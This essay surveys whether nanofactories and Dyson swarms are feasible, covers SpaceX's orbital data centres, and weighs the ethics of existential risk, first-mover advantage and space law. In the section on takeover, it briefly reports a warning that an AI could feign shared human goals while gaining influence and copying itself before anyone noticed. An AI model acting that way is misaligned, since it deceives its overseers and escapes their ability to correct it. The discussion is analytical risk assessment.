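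Experiments are also slow because people have to order parts, prepare samples, repair equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. titotal guessed that at the 2023 pace nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they were possible at all. Machine learning would help with some calculations, but to use fully automated laboratories, an AI would first have to get them built without nanotechnology.

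titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard and that the field was "fairly dead", but CBN Nano Technologies has since placed such pairs on silicon. The criticism of simulations looks stronger, because CBN could not tell from its own calculations beforehand whether the placement would work.

Another critical post, *Grey goo is unlikely*, revives Smalley's claim that controlling a reaction this precisely takes something very much like an enzyme. CBN's tools are exceptions, but the claim may still hold for many of the reactions a complete factory would need.

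Several readers objected that the 2023 essay missed the point because it assumed that AI would not rapidly become far more intelligent than people over the following decade. Yudkowsky is worried about the scenario in which it does. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that human researchers, or AI systems of similar ability, could build nanofactories soon. It is much less informative about what a superintelligence could do, and titotal asked readers to take anyone's guesses about this, including his own, with "a double grain of salt".

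### Whether the takeover argument needs this technology

Yudkowsky's defenders also reply that nanotechnology is only an example, and that a superintelligence could use whatever powerful technology worked, so ruling out one doesn't make people safe. Others in the same discussion answer that if someone's favourite example fails, we should be at least a little less confident in the general claim, especially if that person chose it as the clearest case.

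Both can be right. Suppose someone sees four independent ways an AI could gain decisive power, and gives each a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent. If nanotechnology is one of the four and proves impossible, the chance falls to 66 percent. It would fall much further if the other three shared the same weakness, such as needing many slow experiments.

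Nanotechnology matters more to the claim that a takeover would be fast. An AI that had to rely on ordinary robots and factories would need people's help through the several years that Binder expects the first doubling to take. That would give people time to notice that something was wrong, but they might not use it well. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an AI could pretend to share human goals while it gained influence, and by the time anyone found out, it might have made many copies of itself. Doubts about nanofactories are therefore a reason to expect the danger to develop more slowly, but they are only weak evidence that there would be no danger.

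### How far thinking can replace experiments

Most of these disagreements depend on how much a better thinker can achieve without better data. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed an idea from economics and asked what the marginal returns to intelligence are, meaning how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He listed five things that could hold progress back:

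- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and equipment takes time to build.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, safety trials and their own habits.
- The laws of physics can't be broken.

Amodei expects these limits to slow even a very intelligent AI at first. He thinks it would eventually find ways around all of them except the laws of physics, for example by inventing faster experiments. He estimates that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly the same tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider for technology as a whole.

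A tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve. If a fraction f of a project's time goes into steps that AI can't shorten, the project can become at most 1/f times faster, even if AI does all the thinking instantly. A project that spends half its time waiting for experiments can at most double its speed. To become ten times faster, it would have to cut that waiting to a tenth of the original schedule or less.

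MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would choose better experiments, run more of them in parallel and learn more from old data. To account for experiments slowing progress, they raise the required growth in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their footnotes also test a more pessimistic assumption, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because many experiments must be done in sequence. Ten million times more effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this assumption.

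AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of thinking replacing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured during the previous half-century. An AI would have much less to learn from in mechanosynthesis, where CBN's papers report a few hundred trials of a handful of reactions.

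Work in automated laboratories during 2026 supports the same conclusion. In February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40 percent by designing experiments for a robotic laboratory. This took more than 36,000 test reactions, which the laboratory could run quickly because robots already handle this kind of liquid chemistry well. No laboratory can yet run thousands of atomic-scale microscopes in the same way.

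Testing could become much faster once the first arms existed. A million arms working in parallel could confirm Drexler's error rate in under an hour, while a single arm would need about a century. The slowest stage of development is therefore likely to be the beginning, when each experiment still requires a delicate instrument and its result can't be calculated in advance.

The physics of a Dyson swarm is much better understood, and an AI could probably design most of the hardware by calculation, but distance would slow the tests. A spacecraft takes about three and a half months to reach Mercury on a simple direct path. The European and Japanese mission BepiColombo left Earth in 2018 on a route that saves fuel but takes eight years. Better engines could shorten such trips, but engineers would still have to wait to find out how well a mining machine works on Mercury's surface.

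### Data centres in orbit

AI has already given companies a reason to put more solar power in space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. According to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, SpaceX described the plan in its application as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the whole output of its star. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026.

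According to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026), SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all by November 2040. The company told investors in May that it expected to start as early as 2028.

New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites more than 70 metres across that would orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. Each would have solar panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts and a 110-square-metre radiator that sheds heat from both sides. A million of them would produce up to 250 gigawatts. At 20 percent efficiency, their panels would cover about 900 square kilometres, roughly 9,000 times Wright's estimate for all the solar panels placed in Earth orbit so far.

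The satellites would be hard to cool at peak power. If all 250 kilowatts became heat, even a perfect radiator of that size would have to run at about 103 °C, which is hotter than most computer chips can tolerate for long. At 150 kilowatts, it would run at about 58 °C. The satellites could therefore run below peak power or use chips that tolerate more heat.

SpaceX warned investors that its plans were technically complex and unproven, and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via Satellite (2026). Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Concerns raised with the FCC included collisions, satellites that fail before anyone can dispose of them, and debris that might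 hurt people on the ground. SpaceX promised to test each satellite in a low orbit before raising it.

The large number of satellites makes disposal harder. If each lasted five years, about the design life of SpaceX's present communications satellites, the company would have to replace around 550 a day. If one in a hundred failed in orbit and could no longer steer, each five-year generation would leave 10,000 uncontrolled objects in orbit until air resistance brought them down, which can take centuries at the upper end of the planned altitude range.

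Other companies are at an earlier stage. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a small satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and ran AI models on it. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month and plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. When it tested its AI chips in a proton beam, they withstood more radiation than it expected them to receive in five years. Google said launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before the running costs could compete with those of data centres on the ground.

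### Fifty-two doublings

If companies built 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit, somewhat less than half the peak power of SpaceX's full constellation, it would use about 3 × 10^−16 of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The fleet's power would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's output. Going from Starcloud's single chip to 100 gigawatts takes only about 27 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to 1% of the Sun's output (45 doublings) | Years to all of it (52 doublings) |
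|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Fruit flies | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 month | Illustration | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 45 | 52 |
| 3 years | Solar panels on Earth since 1976 | 135 | 156 |
| 5 years | Illustration | 225 | 260 |

The row for solar panels uses a figure from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who report that installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, or almost 17 doublings in about half a century. That is impressive growth for an industry run by people, and building a swarm would require the same pace for three times as long.

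Most of the growth would have to happen far from Earth. A complete shell of solar panels 1,000 kilometres up would catch all the sunlight heading for Earth, but at 20 percent efficiency it would supply only about 460,000 times as much power as the 100-gigawatt fleet, or about 19 doublings. Builders would need to move to orbits around the Sun well before then to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight, and the later doublings would need material from other bodies. SpaceX's satellites don't test the use of such material, because they are built on Earth and launched from there. Even if SpaceX finished its constellation in 2040 and its power then doubled every year, it would not match the Sun's output until about 2090.

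Heat would also lengthen the faster schedules. Suppose the builders make foil weighing one gram per square metre from Mercury's material and keep the planet's surface at 1,000 kelvin. With monthly doubling, they would reach the limit on how fast they can lift material when the swarm was about 4 percent complete. The rest would take almost three more years, so the project would last nearly seven years instead of just over four.

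Research could still save far more time than an early start. A group that started immediately with machines that double in number every year would need about 52 years. If another group first spent ten years developing machines that double every month, it would finish about 35 years sooner, even with the limit on heat. But its machines would have to copy themselves twelve times as fast as Binder's whole economy doubles, in a place where nobody has yet built a factory.

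## What these technologies would mean for the long-run future

A complete swarm around the Sun would supply the same power whether people took a decade or ten thousand years to build it, and the Sun is one of billions of stars in the Milky Way. If people can ever build such swarms, they have so far used very little of the energy and matter within reach, and nearly all the lives those resources could support are in the future. Many philosophers conclude that protecting this future matters more than almost anything else.

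The future could contain a very large number of people even without a Dyson swarm. Thorstad (2023) collects several estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* before criticising them. If Earth had a population of a billion for the next billion years, about 10^16 people would live, or 100,000 times as many as have lived so far. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest 10^27 for a settled solar system and 10^36 for a settled Milky Way.

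### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space late, since starlight that nobody collects is gone for good. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed it contains 10^13 stars.

His higher estimate concerns minds that run on computers. He used Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations a second for a computer that runs on one star and is built with molecular nanotechnology. If matching a brain takes 10^17 operations a second, the number of minds that could run at once is

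10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second by Bostrom's rounding. His lower estimate assumes only ten billion biological people per star, which gives 10^23 people at a time and a loss of more than 10^13 potential lives a second.

Both estimates assume that people would settle the whole supercluster, that no other civilization has already settled it, and that the new lives would be worth living. The higher estimate also assumes that a computer can support a conscious mind. Bradbury's figure is physically possible, since a sphere working at the Landauer limit could do perhaps 100 times more computation. If the computers were only as efficient as today's chips, the loss would be nearer 10^26 lives a second.

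Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for the fastest possible progress. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If the future lasts T years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of D years loses D/T of the future's total value, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of that value in expectation, so it is worth a delay of up to T/100 years. For a future of a billion years, that is 10 million years. By the same reasoning, finishing a year sooner is not worth an added risk of more than one in a billion.

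### Six hours of sunlight

In "Eternity in Six Hours," Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how much energy it would take to start settling other galaxies. Fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, so each probe would need fuel only to stop. In the case the title refers to, a fusion rocket would slow a 30-gram replicator from 80 percent of the speed of light. The fuel would weigh about 450,000 times as much as the replicator, bringing the launch mass to about 15 tonnes.

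Probes at that speed could reach about 762 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach. Sending two probes to each galaxy would take 1.4 × 10^30 joules, less than the energy needed to dismantle Mercury. If the swarm turned a third of the sunlight into power and the launchers lost half of that power, collecting enough energy for the launches would take six hours.

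The time is proportional to the replicator's mass.

| Replicator | Launch mass of each probe | Time with a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 15 tonnes | 6 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 500 tonnes | 8 days |
| 1 tonne | 500,000 tonnes | 23 years |
| 500 tonnes | 250 million tonnes | 11,400 years |

Nobody knows how to build any of the four, including Freitas's 500-ton design, but even the slowest launch would be brief compared with the millions or billions of years the probes would then spend travelling.

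Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If the rocket's exhaust were a fifth slower, each probe would need about 26 times as much fuel. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust could raise it from two to as many as a thousand. These changes would lengthen the six hours to days or months. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the same increase in dust would raise the number of probes per galaxy from about 31 to nearly 10^15, which would rule out the fastest version.

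A partial swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's light could also launch all the 15-tonne probes, in about 700 years. Launching a single probe with humanity's present power supply would take nearly three years.

### Whether merely possible people count

In his totals, Bostrom counts a life that never begins as a loss. Many people disagree, because they think it is good to make people happier but neither good nor bad to create additional happy people. On this view, leaving a distant star uninhabited makes nobody worse off.

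The philosopher John Broome pointed out a difficulty with the view that having a child is neutral. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. The third option is clearly better than the second. But if having the child is neutral in both cases, the second and third options are each exactly as good as having no child, so they must be as good as each other. Defenders of neutrality can answer that having a child and having none can't be ranked, rather than that they are equal. That avoids the contradiction but makes the view harder to apply.

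Bostrom also considers what follows if only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter. Extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a loss he puts on roughly the same scale as poverty or disease. They would lose far more if they had even a 1 percent chance of living to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps because nanotechnology had halted ageing. But they would then also have a reason to speed up development, since old age might kill them first. His ranking of safety far above speed therefore depends on counting people who might never exist.

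Anyone who argues for expansion by counting the future lives it would add has to count the bad lives too. An expansion that spread misery would be worse than none, so the argument also needs a reason to expect the future to go well.

### How much one safer century is worth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that possible people count, and still doubts that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

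v(1 − r) / r.

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, which is close to some well-known estimates for this century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk entirely would add one century's worth, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Removing one percentage point of risk would add about five years' worth, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

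The gain is much larger if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon give way to lasting safety. The table shows how many centuries' worth of value people would gain by cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
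| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that settling space would provide that safety. Settlements on several worlds would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord thinks these have only about a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century. He puts the total risk at one in six, mostly from engineered diseases and AI, either of which might spread between planets. A Dyson swarm would offer little protection against hostile AI, because radio signals could cross it in minutes. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but that protection would come only after many centuries.

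In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad adds that humanity has even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk per century stays below about two in a million. He also questions whether people would fill the space available. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live.

The main reply is that the average risk matters less than the chance that risk eventually falls almost to zero. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10 percent chance that risk can fall that low and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Compared with certain safety, these odds cut the future's expected value a hundredfold, which hardly matters when the estimates run to 10^30 lives or more. A reader objected that this case for reducing risk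 needs an extra assumption, that some technology can remove nearly all the danger from the others. Advanced AI is the usual candidate, and *High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves it out.

The point about birth rates has a similar answer. In a 2025 EA Forum thread, *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david*, one participant noted that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. But another suspected that preventing near-term extinction would mostly just delay it slightly.

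Thorstad's models show that the case for reducing risk depends on a realistic path to lasting safety as well as a long future, but they don't show that no such path exists. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to a "time of perils" in which two more dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of one in a million per century. By Thorstad's formula, cutting risk from 20 to 18 percent is then worth about 160 centuries. The case for reducing risk can therefore hold even if the time of perils is quite doubtful, but it fails if the chance of lasting safety is minute.

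### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Some versions of the argument rely on tiny probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01 percent chance to a future with 10^52 happy people, so cutting extinction risk by one part in 10^20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. If that reasoning is sound, people should hand their wallets to any stranger who promises a large enough miracle in return. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such calculations, however small the probability, "fanaticism".

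One objection is that nobody can estimate a chance of one in 10^20, or even tell whether a given action raises or lowers it. Another is that if infinite value is possible, every action has some chance of leading to it, so expected value cannot rank them.

Ignoring small chances altogether also causes trouble. If each of a million factories ignores a one in a million chance of a deadly accident, an accident somewhere is more likely than not. Defenders add that some small chances are measurable, and in the same forum thread the economist Philip Trammell gives asteroid monitoring as an example. Others in the thread answer that most people who want to protect the far future prioritize AI, where nobody can measure the odds as precisely.

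If work on safety has a reasonable chance of succeeding, the 10^16 lives that Earth could support already make it very valuable. Raising the total to 10^38 with Dyson spheres changes the decision to work on safety mainly for people who are willing to act on extremely small probabilities.

### Who gets there first

Fast-growing industry could also give whoever starts first a great deal of power. If two countries' industries double at the same rate, a head start of h gives the leader 2^(h/τ) times as much industry as the other, where τ is the doubling time. A two-year lead means four times as much industry if the doubling time is a year, and almost 17 million times as much if it is a month. If both countries kept growing until they had used up a resource open to both, the leader would end up with 80 percent of it in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

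A nanofactory could turn a lead into military power more directly. Open Philanthropy notes that designers could build and test each new part on the spot, and suggests that drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be especially worrying products. Chris Phoenix warned that the technology could start an arms race or prompt one country to use force to stop another from getting it.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that even a civilization with no use for other galaxies might send probes there to stop rivals or its own breakaway groups from taking them. If everyone expects others to reason this way, waiting to send probes looks dangerous.

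Several things could prevent a permanent lead:

- Rivals could copy the technology. Designs are only information, and spies or departing employees can carry them.
- Growth could slow. The limit on heat at Mercury would hold the leader back while others caught up, unless the leader kept them away from the planet.
- Rivals could threaten the industry itself. Thin collectors are easy to break, and debris could start a chain of collisions.
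- Other countries could see the lead coming. People whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that only a secret crash programme could surprise close observers of nanotechnology.

Nuclear weapons might also deter a leader from using its advantage, at least until the leader could defend against them. None of these safeguards is certain to work, and all of them are more effective when growth takes years rather than weeks.

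### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, gives every country the right to explore and use space. It bars countries from claiming the Moon, planets or other celestial bodies as territory, and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It also makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires countries to consider one another's interests.

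The Outer Space Treaty doesn't make clear who owns material mined in space. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles from 2020 under which extraction is not in itself a territorial claim. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats such resources as humanity's common heritage, but fewer than 20 countries belong to it.

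These rules suit a small mine better than a Dyson swarm. Taking some ore from Mercury leaves the planet for others, but a company that takes the whole planet has in effect appropriated it. The treaty also sets no limit on how much sunlight one country may collect. It has no court or police, and any member can leave on a year's notice.

New rules are coming slowly. A United Nations working group circulated draft principles on space resources in 2025 and is due to finish in 2027, but the principles would be only recommendations. SpaceX needed approval from only one country's regulator for its million satellites. In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse list space governance among the problems that rapid AI progress could make urgent. Countries may find it easiest to agree to share resources before they know which of them will lead.

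Some decisions may be irreversible. In an interview, *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Sandberg pointed out that a signal can now travel between any two humans within a seventh of a second. Once their descendants are too far apart to coordinate, it will be too late to agree on common rules, so he suggested deciding beforehand what should be true for all of them.

### Abundance and the vulnerable world

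A nanofactory that could make medicine, computers and solar panels cheaply might make weapons just as cheaply. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalised this worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and large facilities. If anyone could have made them from sand and a microwave oven, cities might not have survived.

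He hypothesizes that continued progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that civilization will then probably be devastated unless it changes in important ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. If one person in a billion would use a cheap weapon of this kind, that is about eight people worldwide.

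A nanofactory without restrictions might be what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. It might also tempt a government to strike first if cheap weapons let the attacker destroy an enemy's forces before they could respond. The danger is greater if Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is right, because people would then eventually develop every important technology that is possible, including the dangerous ones, as long as research continues.

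In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research, but thinks that general protection might require very intrusive surveillance and much stronger global government. He acknowledges that these could make tyranny easier to establish and harder to escape. His argument doesn't prove that we will discover a technology that destroys civilization by default, and defences may improve as quickly as weapons. But abundance alone would not bring safety, because a person who wants to destroy a city may still want to when food and energy are cheap.

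### Which conclusions need the full technology

The most spectacular numbers depend on the most speculative machines, while the concerns about power and weapons need much less.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What is enough for a weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Most possible lives lie in the future | A long period of low risk | Earth alone, with 10^16 lives |
| Delay costs 10^29 lives a second | Conscious computers using nearly every star in the supercluster | Ten billion people per star, for 10^13 lives a second |
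| Probes can leave for 762 million galaxies in six hours | A complete sphere and a 30-gram replicator | A millionth of a sphere and 700 years |
| The first holder could gain a lasting lead | Industry that outgrows its rivals | Ordinary robots and factories, with a long enough head start |
| Small groups could make devastating weapons | Cheap production of one such weapon | A narrow tool, with no need to copy itself |

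Even ten billion people around each star would need only a tiny part of its light. The weapon in the last row might come from biology or ordinary robotics, so proving nanofactories impossible would rule out only one way to make it.
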